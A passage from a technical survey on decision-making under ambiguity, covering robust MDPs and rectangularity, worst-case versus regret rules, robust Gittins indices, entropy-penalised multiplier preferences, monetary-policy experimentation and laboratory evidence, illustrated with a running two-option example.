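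The equation also leaves out any benefit from learning. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the value on the right-hand side depends on the updated belief $b'$. Here the same function $v$ appears on both sides, computed with the same ambiguity set, so the agent's uncertainty is assumed to stay the same after every observation. The planner can recompute the set as data arrive, but the benefit of doing so is not counted in the plan made today.

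### What rectangularity costs

In Grand-Clément's earlier example, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The example shows how much a guarantee can depend on what Nature is allowed to do. When Nature assigns the actions once, the agent can learn from its first choice and guarantee 4.29. If Nature can swap them before every choice, the agent can do no better than toss a coin each time, and the guarantee falls to 2.37. If Nature can also choose separately for each action, it can send both to the bad state, and the guarantee is zero.

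A weaker form of rectangularity lets Nature choose separately for each state but links its choices for different actions within a state. The version with swapping has this form. The robust equation then maximises over randomised actions, and the best policy may have to randomise.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) treats static models, in which Nature's choice stays the same throughout, as the right ones for many applications. But a static model does not by itself make learning worthwhile. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed set that is rectangular by state and action, some stationary policy achieves the best guarantee even in a static model where the agent may use its whole history. The same holds for a closed set that is rectangular only by state if it is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

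The reason is a duality result. For these sets, the agent's guarantee is the same whether it commits to a policy before Nature chooses or sees Nature's choice first:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V(\pi, P) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{\pi} V(\pi, P)$$

Knowing the true environment in advance would therefore not raise the guarantee, so exploring to find it out cannot raise it either. In the example with the good and bad states, making the set convex adds an environment in which each action leads to the good state half the time. An agent can learn nothing useful in that environment, and no policy can get more than 2.37.

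Rectangularity can also lower the average reward an agent can guarantee when there is no opportunity to learn. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent makes one decision and is equally likely to face it in state A or state B. In A, its best action earns $1-p$ on average. In B, it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average. If Nature chooses $p$ separately for each state, the worst case is $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, so the agent can guarantee only 0. If the same $p$ applies in both states, the agent can take the gamble with probability 1/2 and earn 1/4 on average whatever $p$ is.

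Shared unknowns of this kind are common. In *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, Wang and Si (2026) give the example of patients whose genetic background affects many transitions at once. They also point out that a statistical estimate of a whole transition table often comes with one joint confidence region, in which a large error in one entry leaves less room for errors in the others. For example, if the squares of 100 errors can add up to at most 1, the errors themselves can add up to at most 10. The smallest rectangular set containing this region allows every error to reach 1 at once, for a sum of 100.

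A planner who uses the robust Bellman equation needs the rectangularity assumption. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct guarantee for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the ambiguity set is rectangular by state once all mixtures of its members are added. For any other convex set, the equation gives the guarantee against the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it, and that guarantee may be much lower.

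### The two-option example in the worst case

In the two-option example, let $p$ be the probability that the untried option yields 9 rather than 2. Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies in a set whose smallest member is $q$.

First let Nature choose a new $p$ in every round, with a fresh draw deciding the payoff. Let $W_n$ be the highest total the agent can guarantee with $n$ rounds left. The untried option pays $9p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 7p$ on average, so Nature does the most harm by choosing $q$. Whatever the agent has seen, Nature can make the same choice again in the next round, so the later rounds are worth $W_{n-1}$ after any action and any payoff. Therefore

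$$W_n = \max\{5,\; 2+7q\} + W_{n-1}$$

and, since $W_0 = 0$, the total is $n$ times the larger of 5 and $2+7q$. The agent takes the untried option only if $q$ exceeds 3/7, however long the horizon. An observation has no value in this plan because it rules out nothing that Nature might do later.

Now let Nature choose $p$ once, before the first round, and let a single draw with that probability make the option good or bad for the whole problem. As before, a trial in the first round gains $4pT - 3(1-p)$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the worst case is again $q$, and the trial raises the guarantee when

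$$q > \frac{3}{4T+3}$$

With $q = 0.2$ and ten rounds, the agent can guarantee an average total of 55.6 by making the trial. If Nature chose again in every round, the agent could guarantee only 50.

The result depends as much on the single draw as on the single choice of $p$. If Nature fixed $p$ once but a new draw with that probability decided the payoff in every round, the threshold would return to 3/7. When $p$ equals $q$ and $q$ is below 3/7, the untried option averages less than 5 in every round, and an agent that knew this would never take it. Experimenting cannot improve the guarantee, because there is no better option to discover in the least favourable environment.

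If $q$ is zero, the agent never tries the option, even when a single trial would show for certain whether it is good. In the worst case, the option is certain to be bad, so trying it once guarantees only $5T-3$, compared with $5T$ for never trying it. Randomising does not help, because trying the option with probability $x$ lowers the guarantee by $3x$. A longer horizon does not help either, because the worst case never includes the gains from a good option.

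### The same example under worst-case regret

Minimizing worst-case regret leads to the opposite choice, even with $q = 0$. If the agent tries the option in the first round and it is bad, the regret is 3. If the agent never tries it and it is good, the regret is $4T$, because the agent collects 5 instead of 9 in every round. Since $4T$ is greater than 3 even when $T = 1$, an agent choosing between these two plans will try the option.

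Randomising lowers the worst-case regret a little further. If the agent probes with probability $x$, its expected regret is $3x$ when the option is bad and $4T(1-x)$ when it is good. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{4T}{4T+3}$$

and a worst-case regret of $12T/(4T+3)$. For ten rounds, the agent probes with probability 0.93 and its worst-case regret is 2.79. The probability of abstaining, $3/(4T+3)$, equals the earlier threshold for $p$. At that value of $p$, an agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between probing and abstaining, and its expected regret is as large as Nature can make it.

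The table compares the rules at three horizons. The regret column assumes a single draw and allows $p$ to be any value from 0 to 1.

| Rounds | Worst-case value, Nature chooses every round: try if $q$ exceeds | Worst-case value, one choice and one draw: try if $q$ exceeds | Worst-case regret: probability of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

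Minimizing regret leads the agent to probe here because it can use what it learns. If Nature could choose again each round whether the option is good or bad, and the benchmark were the better option in each round, the agent would face the one-round problem every round. It would take the untried option with probability 4/7 each time, and its regret would grow by 12/7 per round.

### Policies that learn about a fixed environment

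The obvious remedy is to let Nature choose once, drop rectangularity and allow policies that use the whole history, but such models are hard to solve. For general uncertainty sets, even evaluating a stationary policy in the worst case can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats doing this evaluation efficiently as important for practical use.

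Grand-Clément's proof that finding the worst case is computationally hard uses a problem in which the agent has no choices. The agent moves between states and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in its starting state, so Nature picks transitions that delay its return. The ambiguity set limits the average delay to the number of states. The agent's reward reaches its theoretical minimum only if some route passes through every state exactly once before returning. An efficient method for finding the worst case could therefore also determine efficiently whether any given network has such a route, which is a standard hard problem.

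The best policy is also hard to find because the right action may depend on everything the agent has seen, and the best policy for one uncertain starting point may not be the best for another. The agent can get within any chosen margin of the best guarantee by using its history for a limited number of rounds and then following a fixed rule. With this method, a smaller margin requires more rounds.

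In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) examined whether the robust Bellman equation holds for 36 combinations of the information available to the agent and to Nature, the shape of Nature's set and whether the agent may randomise. All the sets were rectangular at least by state. The equation holds in 31 combinations. In the other five, the agent's policy can vary with time or history in a way that Nature's choice cannot. Wang, Si and colleagues link these failures to the agent's ability to learn about Nature's choice through well-chosen actions, which is also what makes exploration useful.

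For very long problems, the equation can be avoided. Wang and Si judge policies by their average reward per round over an unlimited horizon. They prove that a policy achieves the best worst-case average if its regret per round goes to zero in every environment in the ambiguity set. Such a policy eventually earns as much per round as the best policy for whichever environment it faces. No policy can guarantee more than the best achievable average in the least favourable environment, and this policy achieves that average. The proof does not require rectangularity, so ordinary learning algorithms can be optimal for the worst case.

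The result requires that a policy with vanishing regret exists. In Wang and Si's counterexample, the first action leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round or to one that gives none, and the agent does not know which action leads where. Every policy therefore loses at least half of the available reward on average in one of the two environments. Roughly, a policy with vanishing regret exists if the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run.

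The theorem allows exploration but does not require it. In the two-option example with unlimited rounds, one bad trial of the uncertain option lowers the total reward by 3 but does not change the long-run average. An agent therefore guarantees an average of 5 whether or not it tries that option.

Over a finite period, the reward lost to exploration matters again. A typical learning algorithm can fall behind the guaranteed average, with a total shortfall that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Wang and Si designed a policy that keeps this shortfall bounded. It starts with the best policy for a worst-case environment and tests statistically whether the data contradict that environment. If they do, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage, and each new stage is longer than the last. This works well when ordinary actions are informative. In the two-option example, the test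 would never give a reason to switch, because the known option yields 5 whether the other option is good or bad.

### Which standards fit dynamic programming

A planner that keeps the recursion over states has few alternatives to the worst case that would avoid this excess of caution. Of the risk measures Benyamine and colleagues studied, only the worst case and the best case fit the recursion when the environment is static. When the environment is resampled, expected value is the only other measure that fits.

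The proof begins with a small decision process that forces any compatible measure to meet several conditions. If all values double, the measure must double, and the measure of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their measures. The exponential criterion, converted back into units of reward, fails the doubling condition, and CVaR fails the condition on sums. For example, if two independent quantities are each equally likely to be 0 or 10, each has a CVaR of 0 at a risk level of 0.5. Their sum is 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/2, so its CVaR, the average over the worst half of its distribution, is 5.

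The remaining candidates are mixtures of the worst case, the mean and the best case, and a further condition on products of independent quantities rules out any that combines two or more of these. Benyamine and colleagues also considered requiring that a measure change only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. The worst case fails this requirement, because even a tiny probability of a terrible environment can change it completely. If this requirement replaces the one that a measure never ranks a lower value above a higher one, only expected value fits for resampled environments, and nothing fits for static ones.

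A planner who faces a static environment and wants a recursion over physical states alone must therefore plan for either the best case or the worst case. In the two-option example with $q = 0$, a best-case planner values the untried option at 9 per round and chooses it, while a worst-case planner values it at 2 and rejects it. Neither calculation includes the value of the information from a trial. The best-case planner tries the option anyway, and it benefits if it replans after seeing the result.

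Standards between the extremes, such as quantiles and CVaR, need other methods. A planner can enlarge the state or reapply the risk measure at each step, as described earlier, or use gradient methods, which improve a policy's score directly, without recursion. However, the best policy may depend on history and be awkward to represent. None of these methods makes the problem easy in general, because maximising a quantile is NP-hard for both static and resampled environments, and maximising expected value is NP-hard for static ones.

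### Guarantees without a prior

The main argument for worst-case planning is that its guarantee does not depend on a prior. Suppose a planner builds the ambiguity set from data, using a method that captures the true environment with probability 95 per cent, and then computes a guaranteed value $z$. Whenever the set contains the true environment, the policy's value there is at least $z$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 95 per cent, as Grand-Clément notes. This probability is the method's reliability over repeated samples of data, whatever the true environment is.

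An agent that maximises expected value has no such protection against a poorly chosen prior. In the two-option example with a hundred rounds, it tries the untested option if it assigns a probability of 0.01 to that option being good, but not if it assigns 0.005. Few people could justify choosing one of those probabilities over the other for an option that nobody has tried. A mistake loses only 3 here, but the loss could be far larger in other problems.

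The main objection is that the guarantee can be too low to be useful. Wang, Si and colleagues warn that an overly powerful adversary makes the agent prepare for unrealistic scenarios and behave too cautiously. Rectangular sets, which let the adversary choose the worst point for every state-action pair at once, make this worse when there are many states and actions. With 40 state-action pairs and an independent 95 per cent confidence region for each, all 40 regions contain the truth only about 13 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent overall, each region needs a confidence level of about 99.9 per cent, so it must be wider.

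The objection is more serious if the environment stays fixed, because a model in which Nature chooses afresh each round then leaves out real opportunities to learn. But hidden variables can make an environment's behaviour depend on its past in ways the agent cannot observe, and Wang, Si and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary for such cases. Evidence from earlier rounds may then be a poor guide to later ones, which makes it easier to justify a plan that gives this evidence little weight.

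## How ambiguity lowers the appeal of an untried option

Many agents are between the extremes of trusting a single prior and considering every environment possible. They have some idea of how likely an untried option is to be good, but no single probability they would rely on. The Gittins index shows how much this ambiguity matters. It measures an option's appeal, including the value of what the agent could learn by trying it.

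### The Gittins index

An option's Gittins index is a sure payment per round. It is set so that the agent is indifferent between taking the payment for ever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment at any later time. The index equals

$$\nu = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]}$$

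where $\tau$ is the number of rounds for which the agent uses the option before it stops. The agent can decide when to stop in light of the results so far.

In the two-option example, suppose that the problem has no fixed end, the discount factor is 0.9 and the untried option is good with probability 0.2. The option then pays 3.4 on average, but its index is 7. An agent that gives up a sure 7 for one trial loses 3.6 on average in that round. With probability 0.2, it finds that the option pays 9 and gains 2 over the sure payment in every later round. Those gains have a discounted value of 18, and a 0.2 chance of 18 is worth 3.6, so the agent breaks even.

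For an agent that maximises expected value, the index is never below the estimated mean, because the agent could always stop after one round and collect the mean. The index exceeds the mean when the agent would keep the option after a good result and drop it after a bad one. The excess grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.99, the index in the example is 8.73.

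Gittins and Jones proved in the 1970s that an agent maximises its expected discounted reward by always using the option with the highest index, provided the options are independent and do not change while unused. The agent can compute each option's index separately, so it solves a small problem for each option instead of one large planning problem.

Weber later proved the theorem by imagining that the agent pays a fee each time it uses an option. The fee starts at the option's index. If the results become so poor that the agent would rather quit, the fee falls just enough to make continuing worthwhile. With these fees, no policy's expected rewards can exceed its expected fees. An agent that follows the index rule breaks even, because it never leaves an option while that option is still profitable. It also pays the highest fees first, which maximizes their total discounted value. Its expected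 reward is therefore as large as any policy can achieve.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, point out that the Gittins index is typically a form of upper confidence bound, so an agent that simply maximises expected value looks optimistic. They develop a robust version of the index to reconcile this optimism with caution.

### From one prior to a set

If the agent has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of models for an option, it can judge each stopping rule by its worst case. In terms of rewards, the robust index is

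$$\nu_{\text{rob}} = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]}$$

The table gives this index for the untried option, assuming that Nature chooses $p$ once and that a single draw then makes the option permanently good or bad. Each set of values for $p$ is centered on 0.2, where the average payoff is 3.4.

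| Values of $p$ in the set | Index at discount factor 0 | Index at 0.9 | Index at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 only | 3.40 | 7.00 | 8.73 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2.70 | 5.68 | 8.42 |
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 2.35 | 4.41 | 7.88 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, widening the set from 0.1–0.3 to 0.05–0.35 lowers the index below 5, so the agent no longer tries the option. A more patient agent with the wider set would still try it. As before, patience has no effect when the set includes 0.

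Li proved that the main classical results still hold when a set of priors replaces a single prior. With one uncertain option and one known option, the best plan is still to use the uncertain option until its index falls too low and then switch. With several uncertain options, an index theorem still holds. Ambiguity about an option makes the agent less willing to try it, while ambiguity about the other options makes the agent more willing. For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 must choose between two untried options of the kind in the table. If $p$ is at least 0.1 for one and exactly 0.2 for the other, the agent starts with the second, whose index is 7. If the second option's set widens to 0.05–0.35, its index drops to 4.41 and the agent starts with the first, even though it has learned nothing new about the first.

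Risk, by contrast, usually makes an untried option more appealing. Suppose that $p$ is known to be 0.2, but the option pays 13 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. The average is still 3.4, yet at a discount factor of 0.9 the index rises from 7 to 9.57, because the agent collects the larger prize in every later round if the option is good and suffers the worse outcome only once if it is bad. Greater ambiguity about $p$ has no such advantage, because the agent judges each stopping rule by the least favourable $p$. Li suggests that ambiguity could therefore explain why people experiment too little with new technologies and consumer products, which risk alone would typically make more attractive to try.

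In the table, the robust index always equals the ordinary index for the lowest $p$, so an observer could not distinguish the ambiguity-averse agent from a pessimist with a single prior. Li's dissertation, *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, shows that in other cases the robust index can be strictly lower than the ordinary index for every prior in the set.

For example, suppose an option pays nothing on its first use but shows a red or a green light, each with probability 1/2. From then on it always pays either 10 or 0. The agent considers two models. In one, red means 10 and green means 0, and in the other, the reverse. An agent that knew which model was true would continue only after the right colour, which gives an index of 8.18 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that must allow for both models cannot rely on the colour. The best rule it can commit to is to use the option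 a second time whatever the light shows, which lowers the index to 7.56. The index falls because an agent with a set of priors needs one stopping rule that works for all of them, whereas an agent with a single prior can fit the rule to that prior. This problem doesn't arise in the two-option example because a higher $p$ is better under every useful stopping rule.

### Why a separate index can fail

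Whether an index rule is optimal for several options depends on what Nature may do. Caro and Gupta studied options whose states change over time with ambiguous transition probabilities, which Nature can choose afresh at each step. They defined a robust index by comparing each option with a sure payment $\nu$ per round. For an option in state $i$ that pays $r(i)$, the highest guaranteed value satisfies

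$$V(i) = \max\Big\{ r(i) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_j P_{ij} V(j), \;\; \frac{\nu}{1-\gamma} \Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the option's ambiguity set. The index of state $i$ is the payment that makes the two terms equal. As $\nu$ rises, the agent prefers the sure payment in more and more states, so the index is well defined. It gives the optimal policy for one uncertain option and one sure payment, but Caro and Gupta found that it does not solve the robust Bellman equation for several uncertain options.

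Cohen and Treetanthiploet trace the failure to Nature, the adversary in the robust Bellman equation, which can choose one option's transitions according to the states of all the others. Suppose that using option A once fixes its reward in every later round, and that Nature can make this reward either a certain 6 or a fair gamble between 10 and 0. If the agent's only alternative gives 0, the gamble is worse for the agent because it averages 5. If the alternative gives 5, the agent can fall back on it when the gamble fails, which raises the average to 7.5 and makes the certain 6 worse. When the alternative is uncertain, the worst-case model of A changes with what the agent learns about the alternative, and a number computed from A alone cannot reflect this.

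Their own version gives each option a separate ambiguity set and requires the options to remain independent under every combination of models. The worst-case model for one option then can't depend on the state of another. However, worst-case values calculated at different times may no longer agree. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a fair coin matches a second coin of completely unknown bias. Before either coin lands, the bet wins with probability 1/2 whatever the bias, so its worst-case value is 1/2. Once the fair coin has landed, the worst-case value is 0, because the unknown coin might be certain to show the other side. An agent that chooses which option to use also chooses which result it sees first, so the ordinary recursion no longer applies. The same drop in value can lead a cautious agent to decline free evidence.

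Cohen and Treetanthiploet recover a weaker form of optimality by keeping Weber's fees, which they set with the robust index. They prove that no policy has a worst-case profit above zero, and that the index rule achieves zero and pays the highest fees first. Under ordinary expectation, it would follow that the index rule also earns the most. This does not follow under worst-case valuation, because the model that minimises reward minus fees may not be the one that minimises reward. The index rule is still best for an agent that must pay the index rule's fees whatever policy it follows.

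Such an obligation can change which policy an ambiguity-averse agent prefers. Suppose that the average reward of plan H is between 4 and 6, and that of plan G is between 3 and 9. The agent prefers H because its worst case is better. Now suppose that the agent already owes half the reward of each plan. If it chooses H, it is left with half of H's reward minus half of G's, which could be as low as −2.5. If it chooses G, the worst result is −1.5, so it now prefers G. Cohen and Treetanthiploet's theorem therefore justifies the robust index only relative to a particular set of obligations. They leave open when the resulting optimal policy is unique. Their definition reduces to the ordinary one if each set of models contains only one model.

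An advantage of their approach is that the ambiguity set can shrink as data arrive. Caro and Gupta's model fixes the amount of ambiguity, and it is not clear how to include learning in it.

### A simulation with fifty options

Cohen and Treetanthiploet tested the robust index on options that impose a cost of 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise no cost, so the best option has the lowest probability. At each step, Nature can choose any probability in a credible interval, a range that contains a share $k$ of the posterior, called the credible level. At $k = 0.8$, the interval is about 0.30 to 0.70 for an option that has produced five costs in ten trials, and 0.48 to 0.52 for one that has produced 500 in 1,000.

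They compared each option's index with its estimated probability of a cost. An index below the estimate means the agent treats the option as better than its record. The index was typically lower with a discount factor closer to 1, and it was higher with a larger $k$. The gap between the index and the estimate almost disappeared for options with many trials, because the agent had little left to learn or guard against.

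With a discount factor of 0.9999 and $k = 0.8$, or a discount factor of 0.95 and $k = 0.5$, the agent was optimistic about options that seemed good and pessimistic about options that seemed bad. Cohen and Treetanthiploet compare this with prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky describe how people distort probabilities when making decisions. In their own model, similar distortions result from combining learning with caution and are not built in.

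In the main simulation, an agent chose among 50 options 10,000 times, after ten initial trials of each. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times, with new true probabilities each time. They measured the agent's regret relative to always choosing the best option, and counted how often it chose any other option.

With a discount factor of 0.9999, raising $k$ from a low level reduced typical regret, and a suitable level also made regret vary much less between runs. However, the agent may have played inferior options more times, and setting $k$ too high clearly made the results worse. A very cautious agent relied on familiar options early and often failed to find the best one. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 made this problem worse, because the agent also gave less weight to possible later gains.

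At $k = 0.8$ and a discount factor of 0.9999, average regret was fairly low even though the agent often used inferior options. This can happen when several options are nearly as good as the best, because choosing one of them adds little regret per play. Finding the best option can also take too long. With 10,000 plays spread evenly over 50 options, each gets 200 trials, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.1 between probabilities near one half. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 800 trials of each.

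The simulation therefore favoured agents that settled for a good option. A greedy agent, which always used the option with the lowest estimated cost, also had low average regret and played inferior options many times. The standard upper confidence bound rule, which does well over much longer runs, was still exploring heavily after 10,000 plays, so its regret was high.

### A penalty on departures from a reference model

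A set of models has a sharp edge. The agent guards fully against every model inside it and ignores every model outside. Multiplier preferences, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced into economics, replace the edge with a penalty. The agent has a reference model $P$, and Nature can choose any other model $Q$ but pays a price that grows with its distance from $P$. The agent values a random reward $G$ at

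$$\min_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[G] + \kappa\, R(Q \,\|\, P) \big\} = -\kappa \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-G/\kappa}\big]$$

where $R(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(Q/P)]$ is the relative entropy, which is zero when the models agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A small $\kappa$ makes departures cheap for Nature and so represents strong ambiguity aversion. As the right-hand side shows, these preferences lead to the same choices as the exponential criterion, with $\lambda = 1/\kappa$. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, build on this long-known link between aversion to risk and robustness.

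Researchers have applied both forms of ambiguity to bandits. Caro and Gupta limit the relative entropy of Nature's choice in each period, whereas Kim and Lim leave Nature's choice unrestricted and add an entropy penalty to the agent's objective. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) uses the penalty in a model with one known and one ambiguous option, such as an established treatment and a new one. The known option yields $r$ per unit of time. The ambiguous option yields either a high or a low average rate, plus continuous random noise. The agent has a single prior for whether the rate is high, but does not trust its model of the noise.

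A version with one decision shows how the penalty works. Suppose that the known option pays 1 and the ambiguous one pays 2 or 0 on average, plus normal noise with variance 1. Lowering the mean of the noise by $h$ has a relative entropy of $h^2/2$, so Nature minimises $-h + \kappa h^2/2$. Nature's best choice is $h = 1/\kappa$, and it lowers the agent's valuation of the option by $1/(2\kappa)$. If the agent believes that the option is good with probability $p$, it chooses the option when

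$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4\kappa}$$

The threshold is 0.5 without ambiguity aversion, 0.625 at $\kappa = 2$ and 0.75 at $\kappa = 1$. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the threshold reaches 1, so the agent refuses the option no matter how good it believes the option to be.

Adding a second period gives the agent a reason to experiment. In Pourbabaee's example, the payoffs are the same and Nature can set the mean of the noise to −0.5 or 0.5. Nature always chooses −0.5 in the last period, so the agent's threshold in that period is 0.75. In the first period the agent can accept a lower probability, because it can return to the known option after a poor result. If it must commit fully to one option in each period, does not discount, and allows for Nature's choice of −0.5 when it interprets the results, the first-period threshold is about 0.65. Without ambiguity, both thresholds are lower, at about 0.38 in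 the first period and 0.5 in the second.

Pourbabaee solved the full model in closed form. The agent uses the ambiguous option until its belief that the option is good falls below a threshold, then switches to the known option. The threshold always rises with ambiguity aversion. Nature's choice affects both the current reward and what the agent infers from it, because a given result is stronger evidence of a good option if the noise lowered that result. The agent can still update to a single posterior because it can work out Nature's best choice.

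An expert who gives unambiguous information about the option makes the agent more conservative. Pourbabaee proves that the threshold for choosing the option is at least as high with the expert as without. The agent has less need to try the option to learn about it, because the expert's information can serve as a substitute. The expert is most valuable when the agent would otherwise choose the ambiguous option without strong evidence that it is good.

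### Distrust of the models and distrust of the prior

Pourbabaee's agent trusts its prior but not its model of the noise. Other agents may trust each model they consider and doubt only the probabilities they assign to the models. A series of studies on monetary policy examined both kinds of doubt.

In the 2005 study described earlier, Cogley and colleagues considered a central bank with two models of the American economy. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment even when people expect it. In the second, which they associate with Robert Lucas, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so planned inflation does not reduce it. The models fit the data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well but lead to very different policies.

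The first of their two Bellman equations includes the bank's probability for each model in the state, and $V$ is the value of the best plan. In the second, the bank plans as though its probabilities will never change, but it still updates them each quarter before planning again, so it learns from experience without trying to. Let $W$ be the value this second policy actually achieves. The difference $V - W$ is the value of deliberate experimentation, and the difference between the actions the two policies choose in the same situation shows how much of the bank's action is an experiment.

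Experimentation had little value, at most about 0.000025 in the main version, while the losses from inflation and unemployment that the bank was trying to reduce ranged from roughly 0.005 to 0.035. Experimentation did speed up learning somewhat. When the bank began with equal probabilities on the two models and unemployment at its natural rate, and the Samuelson–Solow model was true, the median time to become almost certain of the truth was 39 quarters with experimentation and 45 without. If the Lucas model was true, it was 87 quarters with experimentation and 93 without.

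The value of experimenting depended on how much the bank already learned from ordinary policy. A bank that leans towards the Samuelson–Solow model varies inflation in response to unemployment, which also tests the model. A bank that leans towards the Lucas model keeps inflation near zero and learns only from random shocks, so it has more to gain from an experiment. The value of experimenting also rose substantially when the bank's weight on inflation increased from 0.1 to 1, because the bank then varied inflation less for ordinary reasons. At a weight of 16, the penalty on inflation was so large that the value fell again.

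These calculations assume that one of the two models is exactly right and that the bank knows its coefficients. *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008) relaxes these assumptions. The bank in this paper fears that both models are wrong in some details and that its prior over them is wrong too. The paper computes robust policies for each fear and finds that the two affect the decision rule differently.

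Relative entropy allows an analyst to separate these doubts. Let $P$ be a reference distribution over both the model $M$ and the data $D$, and $Q$ an alternative. The distance between them splits into

$$R(Q \,\|\, P) = R(Q_M \,\|\, P_M) + \mathbb{E}_{Q_M}\big[R(Q_{D \mid M} \,\|\, P_{D \mid M})\big]$$

where $R(Q_M \,\|\, P_M)$ measures the change in the prior over models, and the other term measures the average change in what each model predicts. An analyst can set a different penalty for each. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, make the corresponding distinction between a prior over parameters and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each value of the parameters.

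The two-option example shows why the doubts can have different effects. An agent that doubts only its prior fears that $p$ is lower than it seems. With multiplier preferences and $\kappa = 10$, its threshold is the same as the one found earlier for $\lambda = 0.1$, and it barely falls as the horizon grows from ten rounds to a hundred. With a longer horizon, Nature also gains more from shifting probability towards the bad option.

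Now suppose that the agent trusts $p$ but fears that the option will pay a little less than either model predicts, and so takes 1 off its reward in every round. The option then pays 8 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. If one trial still reveals which, the agent tries it when

$$p > \frac{4}{3T+4}$$

The threshold is 0.12 for ten rounds and 0.013 for a hundred, compared with 0.07 and 0.007 for an agent with no doubts. Here a longer horizon makes the trial more attractive, because a good option is better than the known one even after the deduction. If the agent subtracted 4 or more, the trial would not be worthwhile at any horizon.

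An agent's distrust of its models can also change over time. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studies an agent that worries less about the true model being missing from its list when one of the listed models explains past observations well. In the long run the agent may behave like an expected-value maximiser, a worst-case planner or something in between, depending partly on how quickly it loses trust in its models when they fail to explain the evidence.

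### Evidence from the laboratory

Anderson (2012) derived a test for whether ambiguity aversion, rather than simple indifference to information, causes people to try new options too seldom. An ambiguity-averse person should have Gittins indices that are too low, and so appear to undervalue what a trial would reveal. But the same person should pay more than an ambiguity-neutral person to learn an option's true average payoff directly, because doing so removes the ambiguity without having to bet on the option first.

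A one-round version of the two-option example shows that ambiguity can lower the value of an untried option while raising the value of information about it. If $p$ is 0.7, the untried option is worth 6.9, and learning whether it is good before choosing is worth 0.9 to the agent. If $p$ may be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, a worst-case agent values the option at only 5.5 but values that information at 1.5. With no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.9, the same ambiguity lowers the option's index from 8.71 to 8.36.

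But the prediction about payment depends on the model. If $p$ is 0.2, the agent would choose the known option without further information and would pay up to 0.8 for the answer. If the agent instead considers a set of values for $p$ from 0.05 to 0.35, worst-case reasoning lowers that price to 0.2. Anderson defines ambiguity aversion differently, as a dislike of variance in the distribution from which the options' average payoffs are drawn.

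Anderson tested the prediction with six two-armed bandits. For each one, participants stated a Gittins index and the amount they would pay for information. The University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* explains that each option either paid or did not pay in a given round, with a probability drawn beforehand from a beta distribution. Buying information was a separate task from choosing between the options. Participants stated indices significantly lower than optimal and were willing to pay significantly more than optimal for information.

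The combination matters because people who simply failed to appreciate information would also have paid too little for it. Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, had already tested other explanations. In one experiment, trying an option had no extra cost and the risk around each option's average was held constant, yet participants still experimented too little. Search costs and ordinary risk aversion therefore could not be the main cause. Anderson also asked participants for their Gittins indices to test whether they overweighted immediate rewards. Their bias towards the present changed over time, whereas under the theory it should stay constant.

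The results of the experiment on ambiguity only partly matched its theory. Participants' errors changed with the number of rounds, but not with small changes in the mean and variance of the options' average payoffs, although ambiguity aversion predicts that they should. Anderson concluded that ambiguity aversion was a likely cause of too little experimentation, along with the mental shortcuts people use when a planning problem is too hard to solve.

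## When a cautious agent declines evidence or stops looking

Anderson's participants paid too much for information that would have revealed an option's true average. But an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse evidence that answers only part of a question, even when it is free. An agent with a single prior never has a reason to refuse free evidence.

### Good's theorem

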